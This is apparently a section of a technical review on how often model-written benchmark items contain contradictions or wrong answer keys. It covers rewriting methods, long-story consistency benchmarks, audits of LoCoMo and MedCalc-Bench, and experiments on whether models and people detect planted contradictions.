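Light edits such as synonyms mostly have a fidelity of around 0.9. MPA edits multiple-choice questions much more heavily, adding a scenario before the question, restructuring the sentence, swapping in synonyms, rewording the options, adding wrong options and shuffling them all. Its fidelity of 0.686 on MMLU is lower than it may look, because a model that got 60% of the questions right in each version would still have a fidelity of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 if its successes in the two versions were independent.

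But a rewrite can lower fidelity without introducing a contradiction. Shuffling the options alone lowers fidelity on MMLU to 0.814, although it changes no statement in an item. Translation into Chinese lowers it to 0.761, although an accurate translation is as consistent as the original. Sun and colleagues say that an update with low fidelity isn't necessarily of poor quality. In one of their examples, the original question asks for the products of the reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, and the new version asks how those products compare with those of other neutralization reactions. The new question is harder, but it contains no contradiction.

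Rewriting did make the answer key wrong for the voting-age question. MPA, which is supposed to preserve a question's meaning, added the words "in the United States", so the grader would now mark a model wrong for correctly giving the American voting age. A wrong key like this lowers fidelity whenever a model answers both the original and the rewritten question correctly.

A contradiction, however, may not lower fidelity. If a model copies "two years" from the passage about Ana, its answer matches the key both before and after the joining date changes. Fidelity stays at 1 for that item, even though the rewritten passage contradicts itself.

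Reading the rewritten questions gives more direct evidence. In *Inference-Time Decontamination*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 move GSM8K's school mathematics problems to a new setting, such as by replacing eggs with candies, while keeping every number and calculation step. If a problem still seemed to resemble the tested model's training data, GPT-4 rewrote it again, up to three times in all. People then compared the new problems with the originals and found that the answer had changed at some step in 3.9% of them.

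Zhu and colleagues report that the reference answers supplied with the changed problems were still correct, apparently because GPT-4 had changed those too, so this figure isn't a rate of contradictions or wrong keys. But a builder who copied the keys from the seed problems would have had a wrong key for about one problem in 25, even though the instructions had ruled out any change to the numbers.

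Sun and colleagues tested a version of the same method on GSM8K and got a fidelity of 0.811, which means that about 19% of results changed. If the answer itself changes in only about 4% of problems, most of those results must have changed for another reason. The new wording may be slightly easier or harder, or the models may solve some problems only some of the time. Neither study counted contradictions.

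### Edits that reach only part of a text

Zhu and colleagues wanted to keep the facts unchanged, but other test builders change them on purpose, often to find out whether a model answers from the passage or from memory. The simplest method is entity substitution, which replaces a name, place or date with another of the same type wherever it appears.

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, made 99,094 items this way from SQuAD and TriviaQA, two collections of questions about passages. A program looks for a name, date or number in the passage that matches the answer, and draws a replacement of the same type from a bank of 76,953 entries. Without using a language model to rewrite the passage, it then replaces every occurrence of the old string with the new one, which becomes the key.

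The program doesn't change pronouns, abbreviations or shortened names. In a passage about Lourdes, it replaced Saint Bernadette Soubirous with Kiyomori as the person to whom the Virgin Mary appeared in 1858. This makes the passage false but not contradictory. If a later sentence mentions "Bernadette", however, the passage seems to describe two different people. The program also leaves in facts that depend on the old name. In a passage about David Soul, it replaced Chicago with the Indian city of Amritsar. In the edited version, he was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and there was a team called the Amritsar White Sox.

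Replacing dates and numbers is more likely to produce a strict contradiction. If the question is when Ana was promoted, and the program changes March 2023 to June 1987, the passage now has her promoted decades before she joined the company. Almost 20,000 of the items, or about a fifth, have a replaced date or number. Only items whose passages contain a related date or quantity can have this kind of contradiction, and Ju and colleagues didn't count those items.

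Ju and colleagues audited 200 items, and all passed. But the audit checked only that the new string was present, the old one was gone, the text had changed and its length was reasonable. "Amritsar, Illinois" would pass all four checks. They acknowledge that they didn't test for consistency of meaning, and suggest an NLI model as a future filter. One of the three examples they print seems to fail even these simple checks. Its key is Sri Lanka, but the quoted passage still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives. This may be a slip in the table, but if it isn't, the item's key conflicts with its context.

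A language model can avoid most of these problems by rewriting the whole passage. It can change the pronouns, leave out the White Sox, and move Ana's joining date along with her promotion. This is why Sclar and colleagues had a model rewrite the entire story when they needed a version with one fact reversed, instead of editing only the sentence containing that fact.

But the model still has to work out everything that depends on the new fact. Sclar and colleagues allowed at most five changes because each additional edit made a reasoning error more likely. They also had to filter out stories in which the intended change had failed, leaving the rewrite compatible with the original fact. With string replacement, the person building the test knows exactly which words are new, whereas a model may also change facts it wasn't asked to change, as the voting-age question shows. Each detail the model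 invents must also agree with all the others, and a longer text has more details.

### Text written at length

*Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) reports contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote in encyclopaedia-style descriptions of people and things. For each sentence, the researchers gave ChatGPT the text up to that point and had it write the sentence again, filling in one fact that had been left blank. A model then judged whether the two versions conflicted. In one case, ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, and then that he was born in 1960. A reader of the descriptions wouldn't have seen these contradictions, because the second versions weren't part of the text.

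The 17.7% therefore measures how often the model gives a different answer the second time, not how often it contradicts itself within one text. It matters most to builders who have a model describe the same person or event in separate calls, for example to write a simulated company's reports and invoices.

Li and colleagues looked for contradictions within single texts. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checker based on the model o4-mini scans each story for five categories of error, picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs and quotes the evidence for each conflict. In one story, a box of donated books has a label dated 1983, but a character named Caroline later recalls that her grandmother donated the books when Caroline was in middle school, in the late 1970s.

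Longer stories have more room for errors, so Li and colleagues calculate the errors per 10,000 words in each story and then average over the stories. The table shows some of the results, including the two largest categories of error, "details" (names, appearances and quantities) and "time" (the timeline and the logic of the plot).

| Model | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words | Details | Time |
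|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 | 0.061 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 | 0.132 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 0.128 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 | 0.201 | 0.129 |
| Grok-4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.670 | 0.307 | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 | 0.163 | 0.440 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.300 | 0.630 | 0.311 |
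| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 | 1.079 | 1.050 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were about a seventh as long, and its error density was six times as high. Errors about details and time were the most common, which is a problem for test builders because questions about a passage often ask who, when or how many.

These densities are probably too low. The checker found only 550 of 1,000 planted errors. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a paper on memory for story-writing systems, also points out that the official score counts each of the 19 subtypes of error at most once per story. A story with three characters' ages wrong therefore has the same count as a story with one wrong.

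With that caveat, the densities can be used to estimate roughly how many errors a test item would contain. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, a 500-word passage would contain 0.026 detected errors on average, or one error in about 40 passages. The rate would be one in about 180 for GPT-5 and one in 6 for MiniMax-M1-80k. Short passages may contain fewer errors than this, because the conflicting statements in the stories were often far apart. Conflicting dates were separated by 30% of the story on average, or 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. But test passages usually contain more facts per word than stories do, which could raise the rate.

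For most models, prompts that supplied only a minimal plot led to more errors per word than prompts that supplied an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an end. Rewriting a seed may therefore lead to somewhat fewer errors than writing a passage from scratch, although the seed also adds facts that the new text must not contradict.

Longer stories contained more errors, and the number rose roughly in a straight line with length. The correlation was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Growth in a straight line suggests that the number of errors per word stays about the same. If each new statement were equally likely to clash with every earlier one, errors would grow with the square of the length, because the number of pairs of statements does. *ConWriter* (2026), which presents another story-writing system, even found fewer errors per word at 12,000 words than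 at 3,000 for some models. It warns, however, that this result came from a limited subset of stories and that a longer text can dilute a small number of errors.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models are less certain at the points where they go wrong. A model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The Shannon entropy of these probabilities,

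H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

is 0 if a single token has all the probability, 1 if two tokens are equally likely, and 2 if four are. In a small Qwen3 model, the average entropy was 1.28 in the passages with errors and 1.07 in the text as a whole, a difference of 19%. In a larger Qwen3 model the figures were 1.28 and 1.14, a difference of 12%.

One proposal is for a system to monitor entropy while it writes and recheck its text when entropy gets too high. It is unclear how well this would work, because names, dates and quantities are hard to predict even in a consistent story, where many different values would fit, and contradictions also tend to involve these details. A better test would compare the entropy of contradictory dates with that of consistent dates, instead of with that of the whole text.

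### Newer models and longer stories

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, tested two more recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 100 of ConStory-Bench's prompts. When each story of about 10,000 words was written in a single call, GPT-5.6 Luna made 5.4 errors per 10,000 words and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 6.2, with each subtype again counted once per story. Li and colleagues' figures for earlier models were 0.1 for GPT-5 and 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

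Models are very unlikely to have become this much worse. Wan and Chen used a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with different instructions, and the number of errors a judge reports depends heavily on such choices. Their instructions limit the judge to errors after a marker in the text. When they left the marker out in a trial with 20 stories, the judge reported little more than a third as many errors, although about the same share of its reports were correct.

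The judge also raised false alarms. Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of consistent statements into stories as controls, and the judge reported a quarter of them as the type of contradiction under test. When they inserted real contradictions, it assigned each one to about four subtypes on average, so one error could count four times. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, ran ConStory-Bench on stories that two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and two GPT models (5.4 and 5.5) wrote using an elaborate planning system. They also report densities in the low single digits, well above Li and colleagues' figure for GPT-5 without any help. Comparisons between models within one study have some value, but the absolute rates aren't comparable across studies.

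The kinds of error were similar for both of Wan and Chen's models. Time and plot was the largest category, followed by factual detail. The most common subtype was a mismatch between quantities.

Wan and Chen also tested what helps a model stay consistent. They had each model write a story chapter by chapter from a fixed outline, with two kinds of memory. With the first, the model saw a summary of the earlier chapters, which it rewrote after each new chapter. With the second, it saw a structured record of the characters, past events and unresolved plot points, and could look up the earlier chapters themselves.

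To compare stories of different lengths, they had the judge check roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before them and count only the errors in those words, because a judge that has to list every error in a very long story misses more of them. In an earlier trial, the judge had reported less than three times as many errors in stories five times as long. If Li and colleagues' checker also misses more errors in longer texts, errors may grow faster with length than their straight line indicates.

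The table shows the results, this time counting every reported error per 10,000 words.

| Model | Memory | 10,000-word stories | 100,000-word stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Summary | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Record | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Summary | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Record | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The error rate rose as the stories got longer, but much less with a record than with a summary. A likely reason is that a summary leaves out details that seemed minor when the model wrote it but matter in a later chapter. The errors that the record prevented fit this explanation. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash's longest stories, the record reduced confusions of names from 0.75 to 0.19 per 10,000 words and halved conflicts over what characters remembered.

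Some kinds of record don't reduce errors. DOME, an older system that stores facts in a linked network called a knowledge graph, produced 16.8 errors per 10,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 9.3 when the model wrote the whole story in one call. Wan and Chen tested DOME on only 20 prompts, but the gap is large.

A record of this kind probably makes little difference for a test passage of a few hundred words, since it didn't help GPT-5.6 Luna even at 10,000 words. It is more likely to be worth the effort for benchmarks built on very long dialogues or large sets of documents, where the model can't access everything it has already written.

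## Audits of published benchmarks

Benchmark builders usually edit and filter model-written items before release, so error rates in raw model text don't show how many faults remain in the released benchmark. Measuring that requires checking the released items. Two such audits, one of a test of long conversations and the other of a test of medical scores, found very different error rates.

### LoCoMo

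Maharana and colleagues released LoCoMo in 2024 to test how well AI systems remember long conversations. Language models wrote each dialogue by playing two people who chatted and exchanged photographs over many sessions. Each person had a persona and a series of life events. Human editors then went through the dialogues to remove inconsistencies. The questions cover the contents of a dialogue, such as when something happened or what a speaker owns.

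Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports 99 errors in 1,540 questions (6.4%), each serious enough to affect a score. The errors include wrong speakers, faulty date arithmetic and invented facts, and not all are contradictions.

In one item, a speaker says on a Thursday that something happened "last Saturday", which was five days earlier, but the key says Sunday. A reader can confirm with a calendar that this is a true contradiction. Another 24 questions contradict the dialogue by attributing statements to the wrong speaker.

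In a third case, the key identifies a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB. The speaker calls it only "this beauty", and the photograph's caption describes "a red sports car". The model name appears only in the picture's search terms, an internal field that no memory system receives. The key therefore includes a detail that nobody could learn from the dialogue, but it doesn't contradict the dialogue, because a Ferrari can be a red sports car.

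The 24 speaker errors alone amount to 1.6% of the questions. The other 75 errors are a mixture of types, so the key contradicts the dialogue in somewhere between 1.6% and 6.4% of the questions. The auditors checked the keys against the dialogues but didn't look for contradictions within the dialogues, so their count can't show how well the human editing worked.

The auditors have a commercial interest. Penfield makes a product that gives AI assistants long-term memory, and its documentation mentions paid plans. Companies in this business advertise their LoCoMo scores, so Penfield may gain if customers stop trusting those scores. It also wants to replace the benchmark, and its *Proposal* outlines a new test of 2,400 questions with a target error rate below 1%. However, Penfield Labs published all 99 errors along with its scripts, so anyone can check a particular error.

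Research papers have reported similar problems. *LazyMem* (2026), which presents another memory system, reports wrong keys for 19 of the 314 LoCoMo questions it used (6.1%). The keys had similar faults, with wrong subjects, wrong dates and claims about time that the dialogue didn't support. With only 314 questions, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 4% to 9%, so the close match with Penfield Labs' figure is partly luck. The errors surfaced during a check of the grader's verdicts, which could easily miss a wrong key if no system's answer exposed it. Still, this is decent evidence that Penfield Labs didn't greatly exaggerate the problem.

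*Mnemosyne* (2025), which describes another memory system, criticizes questions that require inference. One asks what John's degree might be in, and the key is "Political science, Public administration, Public affairs". The system answered "Mechanical Engineering" and was marked wrong, although according to the paper there is a clear argument for that answer. Another asks what personality traits Melanie might say Caroline has. The key lists "Thoughtful, authentic, driven", but a reader could equally infer "Inspiring, strong, passionate" from other sessions. The first key is disputed and the second is incomplete, but neither is clearly a contradiction.

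In addition to the 1,540 questions, LoCoMo has 446 that a system is meant to refuse to answer. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) points out that 444 of them have an empty answer key, and that a grading script distributed with the memory system Mem0 marks every response to an empty key as wrong. A system that correctly refuses therefore scores no better on these questions than one that invents an answer.

For the other questions, published evaluations commonly use the small model GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions, and the judge accepted 62.8% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of vague answers that were on topic but gave none of the details. For systems that give vague answers, the judge's leniency probably distorts scores more than the 99 wrong answer keys do.

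Errors can also carry over into later benchmarks. According to Penfield Labs, LoCoMo-Plus, a successor to LoCoMo, adds a new category of questions but reuses all 1,540 old ones unchanged, including those with errors. Its builders tested their improved grading method only on the new category.

### MedCalc-Bench

Doctors use many scores that combine a patient's age, symptoms and test results into one number. MedCalc-Bench asks models to work out such scores from patient notes. Models helped produce its answer keys. GPT-3.5 matched notes with questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from each note, and scripts combined the values according to each score's rules.

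*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to audit all 1,047 test items. The model received the note, the question, the answer key and the values GPT-4 had extracted, and it could look up scoring rules on the web. It ran five times on each item, and an item counted as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. The audit found 279 likely errors (26.6% of items), spread over 40 of the test's 55 scores.

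The researchers read flagged items and found three recurring faults. One was that GPT-4 sometimes extracted the wrong value from the note. In one case it apparently took a haemoglobin reading for albumin, which gave the patient a physiologically impossible albumin level. Anyone who compares the extracted value with the note can see this kind of contradiction.

Other keys were wrong because of errors in the scripts. One script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted a component twice. Under the convention adopted earlier, this is a wrong key rather than a contradiction, because the item tests the scoring rule.

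The remaining fault was a question that the note couldn't answer. One item asks for a correction to a sodium reading that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient in the note has low blood sugar, so the question's premise contradicts the note. Ye and colleagues put such items in the same category as notes that lack a required value, so their figures don't show how many items are contradictory.

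The physicians reviewed far fewer items than the model did. One physician chose seven flagged items in his specialty and agreed with the model's criticism of all seven. Even if he had picked them at random, that result would be compatible with a true precision (the share of flags that are correct) as low as 65%, at 95% confidence.

Ye and colleagues then had Gemini recalculate the scores without seeing the keys, again in five runs. They accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed, or if three did and another came close. That gave new answers for 887 items. On 220 of these, the new answer fell outside the 5% margin that the benchmark allows. On another 66, the model concluded that nobody could calculate the score from the note. Together, these two groups make up 27.3% of the test.

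The researchers treat the similarity between 26.6% and 27.3% as a sanity check, but it is a weak one because both figures come from the same model. A model that misapplies a scoring rule will probably misapply it in every run, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The two totals could also be similar but consist of different items.

In a stronger test, three physicians worked out the scores for 50 of the items where the old and new answers differed most. Each item went to one physician, who in most cases worked without seeing either answer. The physician's answer matched the original key on 10 items and the recomputed key on 37.

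If the same 80% applied to all 286 disputed items, about 229 would have a wrong key, or 22% of the test. This estimate is rough, because the rate may be lower where the two answers were closer together, and because it leaves out errors among the 160 items on which the model's runs didn't agree. Still, a large share of the keys is almost certainly wrong. The recomputed keys also differed from the physician's answers on 13 of the 50 items, so replacing every disputed key with the model's answer would have left some errors in place and perhaps added new ones.

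Faulty keys lowered leading models' test scores by 16 to 23 points, and they can also harm training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of the small model Qwen3-8B on MedCalc-Bench's training items, rewarding one for matching the original keys and the other for matching recomputed ones. Both copies started at 28% accuracy on the 50 items the physicians had scored. The copy trained on the original keys reached 38.4%, and the copy trained on the recomputed keys reached 51.9%.

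The gap was 8.7 points on the 887 items with recomputed keys, but that comparison favours the second copy because the same process produced both the keys used to train it and the keys used to grade it. On three related test sets, including two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench, the gap was only about one point.

### How auditors choose what to inspect

When a benchmark is too large to read in full, auditors need a way to choose items. Only a random sample gives a direct estimate of the overall fault rate.

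*MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models cope with misleading context, audited a sample of its own released items. Before the review began, a fixed computer procedure picked a set number of items from each group, defined by source and type, so no one could swap an awkward item for a better one. Two annotators then answered three yes-or-no questions about each of the 150 items. They disagreed about one item, and the other 149 passed.

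The result is weaker evidence for some groups than for the whole. The annotators checked only 15 items from each of two groups of 200. By the earlier formula for clean samples, finding no faults in 15 items is consistent with a fault rate of up to 18%. The annotators also belonged to the builders' research group, and they checked whether each text followed its intended design, assuming the source facts were correct.

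A random sample is wasteful when faults are rare, because people spend most of their time reading sound items. The method from Truong and colleagues described earlier, which flags questions on which stronger models do worse, avoids much of this. It rests on the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

P(Xᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

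Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Since a higher θ raises the chance of success on every question, no question should correlate negatively with another question or with the total score.

The study estimates these correlations for each question and ranks the questions by how badly they violate the expectation. Its main measure is the average tetrachoric correlation, which treats each right or wrong answer as the result of cutting off a continuous ability at a threshold. The question about Ana, for example, would rank higher if weak models copied "two years" from the passage and strong ones subtracted the dates.

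The method also catches other kinds of fault. AIR-Bench, a safety test, includes a request in slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means woman. The item is meant to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype, but models that took the word literally and wrote about birds did better than models that interpreted the slang correctly.

For each of nine benchmarks, experts inspected the 50 questions that the method ranked as most suspicious. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. That rate applies only to the top-ranked questions. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 42 confirmed faults would show that at least 4.2% of the questions are faulty, but would set no upper limit.

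On GSM8K, the researchers compared their rankings with an earlier human review that had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Many of these were near the top of the list, but they quickly became less frequent further down, and no single statistic identified them all. The expert who followed the list also found 16 bad questions that the earlier reviewers had missed.

A sound question can fail this test too. If a benchmark measures two skills, and models strong in one tend to be weak in the other, questions on the less-tested skill may correlate negatively with the rest.

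Auditors can also have a model read the items. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, each with its answer key and several models' answers, and asked it to judge whether each question was valid and explain any fault. Human reviewers found about 30 invalid questions. Of these, 28 had grading problems, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key.

In one case, the grader rejected "$7.00" when the right answer was $7. It also failed to match "3 PM" with "15:00", and it sometimes took the last number in a response as the answer when the model was only restating part of the question. These faults lower scores, but they are in the grading program, not in the items. Only two of the 100 questions had a fault in their text or key, so the 30% figure is very weak evidence about contradictions.

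The study reports that o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision, which is hard to reconcile with a sample containing 30 of them. If o1 had flagged all 30, its precision would be 100% with no false alarms and 96.8% with one. The reported figure may be an average over several runs or a different measure. Precision also doesn't show how many invalid questions the model missed.

### From flagged items to confirmed contradictions

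The share of a model's flags that prove correct varies widely between audits. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on people's long-running conversations, reports an audit of all 1,533 items by a model that had played no part in building it. The model raised a serious question about 443 of them, or 29%. People who checked flagged items against the source confirmed a defect in half to three-quarters of them, depending on the group. If that range holds for all 443, between 14% and 22% of the benchmark is defective.

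The auditing model's instructions also affected the results. The first version described one type of key incorrectly and gave no guidance on another type of item, and correcting these mistakes removed hundreds of serious findings. The two versions produced the same decision on whether to flag an item for 1,434 of 1,530 items (94%), but the other 96 equal more than a fifth of the number finally flagged.

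Reviewers who read only flagged items can't find the errors that the auditing model missed. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, the physicians saw items that the model had flagged or where its answer differed sharply from the key, but they saw no random sample of the rest. Without such a sample, nobody can estimate the model's recall, which the Rogan–Gladen correction requires.

Contradictions are hard to count even among confirmed faults. Truong and colleagues sort invalid questions into ambiguous wording, wrong keys and grading problems, with no separate category for contradictions. Some of the invalid questions they found in the professional medicine part of MMLU give conflicting clues about a patient, such as diarrhoea that seems to be caused by antibiotics and a positive test for salmonella. A patient can take antibiotics and also have salmonella, so such a question may only be ambiguous. But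 they would probably also put a question with a real contradiction under ambiguous wording.

Auditors also choose benchmarks for particular reasons. Ye and colleagues chose MedCalc-Bench because it was widely used and nobody had systematically checked the labels that GPT-4 helped to produce. Penfield Labs works in the field that LoCoMo tests. People are also more likely to audit a benchmark in which they have already noticed mistakes, so the rates of 6.4% and about 27% may be higher than the average for benchmarks that models helped to write.

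Penfield Labs compares its 6.4% error rate with the 3.3% average that Northcutt and colleagues found in ten well-known datasets in 2021. Those datasets include image collections such as ImageNet, where the label names an object in a picture. A person or model writing an answer key has more chances to make a mistake when the questions are about dates and speakers in a conversation with many sessions. A fairer comparison would need two sets of questions about the same dialogues, one written by people and one by models, and auditors who didn't know which was which.

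## Experiments with planted contradictions: do models and people notice them?

Planted contradictions can show how many errors a reader misses, which an audit of flagged items can't. Experimenters have used them in two kinds of task, with both models and people. In a detection task, the reader knows that a text may contain an error and looks for it, as a filter would. In an answering task, the reader gets a question with conflicting premises and no warning, as a model does when it is tested on a benchmark that contains a contradictory item. Some models detect contradictions well but almost never mention them when they only have to answer.

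### Planting an error in a story

In Flawed Fictions, a test by Sclar and colleagues, each planted error comes from joining a story's original first act to later acts that GPT-4-turbo has rewritten with one fact reversed. The fact has to be moderately important, because reversing a trivial one might change nothing in the later acts, and reversing a central one could make the story nonsensical.

One of the stories describes refugees on a road in wartime and opens on a late October afternoon. The version with the planted error moves a later scene to a spring morning, with the refugees walking through mist under blooming branches, so several sentences contradict the opening.

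A model then reads the joined story with the changed lines marked and judges whether they create an error. The story is kept only if the model finds an error in at least four of five attempts. This is far easier than finding an error in an unmarked story, because the marks show where to look. After that, at least three people read the story with an explanation of the supposed error, and the majority decides whether the error is real. Half of the examples in these readers' screening test were ones that ChatGPT had misjudged, which helped the researchers catch applicants who were passing the work to a chatbot.

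The readers accepted only about 70% of the stories, although the model had confirmed every supposed error at least four times out of five. A model judge used to confirm contradictions will likely make some mistakes even when it is given the lines to check.

The finished test contains 207 stories with a planted error and 207 originals, with an average length of 731 words.

### Finding errors when told to look

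The table shows how well several detectors told the two groups apart. The false-alarm rates follow from the published accuracy and recall, since half the stories are originals.

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model on every pair of sentences | 53% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 45% | 17% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 42% | 2% |
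| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 83% | 31% |
| English students | 76% | 64% | 12% |

The NLI model scored 91% on a standard test of sentence pairs, but here it flagged almost every story, as expected from the earlier arithmetic on pairs. It pointed to the right sentences in only 2% of the stories with a planted error. Two sentences can seem to conflict when read alone but be consistent because of an event between them in the story.

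Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the students had the same accuracy but would make very different filters. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's items are contradictory. Discarding everything Claude 3.5 Sonnet flags would reduce that share to 2.7% but would also remove 31% of the sound items. Using the students' flags would reduce it to 4.3% and remove 12% of the sound items. Using o1's flags would reduce it only to 6.2% but remove almost no sound items. A builder who can generate replacements cheaply would probably prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one with a small set of expensive items might prefer o1.

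The students, nine undergraduates majoring in English, judged 50 of the stories, with three readings of each. They could earn a bonus for high accuracy, and the researchers estimated that each story would take about 15 minutes. With only 50 stories, the students' 76% could be off by several points, so their tie with the best model is only approximate. Still, the result shows that careful, paid readers miss about a third of planted errors in texts of two or three pages, even when they know what to look for.

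The students mostly overlooked details, while the models more often misunderstood something they had read, such as by taking a character's bluff for an inconsistency or miscounting how many characters were still alive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction in a story where a character says he "will not try any suit more than once" and then tries on several suits.

Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check its own findings roughly halved its false alarms, but also cut its recall from 83% to 63%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. Raising o1's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its accuracy from 71% to 69%. The same change raised the accuracy of o3-mini, a smaller model, from 55% to 63%, but the model got worse at locating the error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 73% when it could reason at length before answering.

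### Finding the right sentences

A detector can flag a contradictory text for the wrong reason, so Sclar and colleagues also asked for the sentences that contain the error and the sentences they conflict with. They accepted an answer that named at least one correct sentence of each kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 83% of the stories with a planted error but located the error in only 64%. This gap makes no difference if flagged items are discarded, but an editor who relied on the model's answers to repair them would often start in the wrong place.

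Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve this step in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. They used ContraDoc, a collection of 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 documents with none. A model lists sentences that may be inconsistent, a program deletes them, and the model checks the remaining text. These steps repeat until the model finds nothing more, and a last pass shortens the list. With both GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, the method was better at finding the planted sentences than other ways of prompting. It didn't clearly help the models decide whether a document contained a contradiction at all.

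### Longer texts and imperfect controls

On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, all the detectors that Sclar and colleagues tried did little better than guessing. The best, o1, reached 61% accuracy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56%. Claude's recall hardly changed (77%), but its false-alarm rate doubled to about 64%. Longer stories contain more pairs of statements that look inconsistent, so the model flagged most of them. The results for shorter stories are a better guide for the many test passages that are only a few hundred words long. For long dialogues or sets of documents, a single reading by a model of this generation would be close to useless.

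Some of the original stories, which were supposed to be sound, contained errors made by their human writers. People judged that 8 of the 37 false alarms raised by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on original stories, and 4 of the 17 raised by o3-mini, were real errors. The researchers removed these stories before calculating the scores. Studies that use unchecked originals as controls probably overstate their detectors' false-alarm rates.

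Another worry is that a model might recognise rewritten prose, or remember the original story, without noticing any contradiction. Sclar and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two other controls. Both models did about as well as before when the controls were complete rewrites in which the reversed fact held throughout. They did much worse when the controls were contradictory stories to which GPT-4o had added an explanation that resolved the conflict. Nobody checked these repairs, so some stories may still have been contradictory. But the models may also have reacted to the apparent conflict and missed the explanation. Models that did this when screening a benchmark would discard consistent items that mention a change of plan or a corrected date.

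### Mathematics questions

Liang and colleagues tested 14 models on MathDebugger, which contains 4,000 synthetic mathematics questions. Half are sound, and the rest include 500 questions for each of the four faults described earlier, including contradictions. The best accuracy was again about 76%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the easier questions and by o1 on the harder ones, although mathematics questions ought to be easier to judge than stories because they leave less to interpretation.

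These scores combine all four faults, so they are a poor measure of how well models detect contradictions, which make up only an eighth of the questions. A model that missed every contradiction and judged everything else correctly would score 87.5%. When told that a question had a fault, the models were fairly good at naming its type. GPT-4o chose the right type for 79% of the easier faulty questions, and Llama 3.3 70B for 78% of the harder ones, compared with 25% for guessing.

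Models that were good at solving problems weren't always good at checking them. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a version of Qwen2.5-72B specially trained in mathematics, judged 68% of the easier questions correctly, compared with 72% for the general version. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 58%, though 38% of its outputs on these questions contained no verdict that the grading program could read.

The human annotators also agreed less about contradictions than about any other fault in a question, even though they had to solve each question before judging it. When a model disagrees with one of their labels, the label may be wrong.

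### Conflicts that need three or more statements

The contradiction about Ana appears only when a reader combines three statements. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* tested such "conditional" contradictions by having Claude 3 Sonnet write sets of three documents. Two expert annotators read 40 of these sets and found a contradiction in only 17. They found 84 of 100 conflicts that were within one document or between two.

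Many of the study's planted contradictions may not have been contradictions, which is at least as likely as the study's conclusion that they were subtle enough to escape experts. The prompt given to Claude 3 Sonnet includes an example in which the Smiths always holiday somewhere tropical in winter, enjoy skiing every winter, and take only one holiday a year. A family that lives near a ski slope could do all of this. A sample from the finished data has two identical descriptions of a successful painter and a third document that says he devotes all his time to a single pursuit. Unless this is a misprint, nothing in the set conflicts. The researchers had no quality control for these texts, whereas people rejected three in ten of the Flawed Fictions errors even after a filter. The 17 of 40 result therefore reflects both missed contradictions and failed attempts to plant them, so it isn't a usable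 estimate of human recall.

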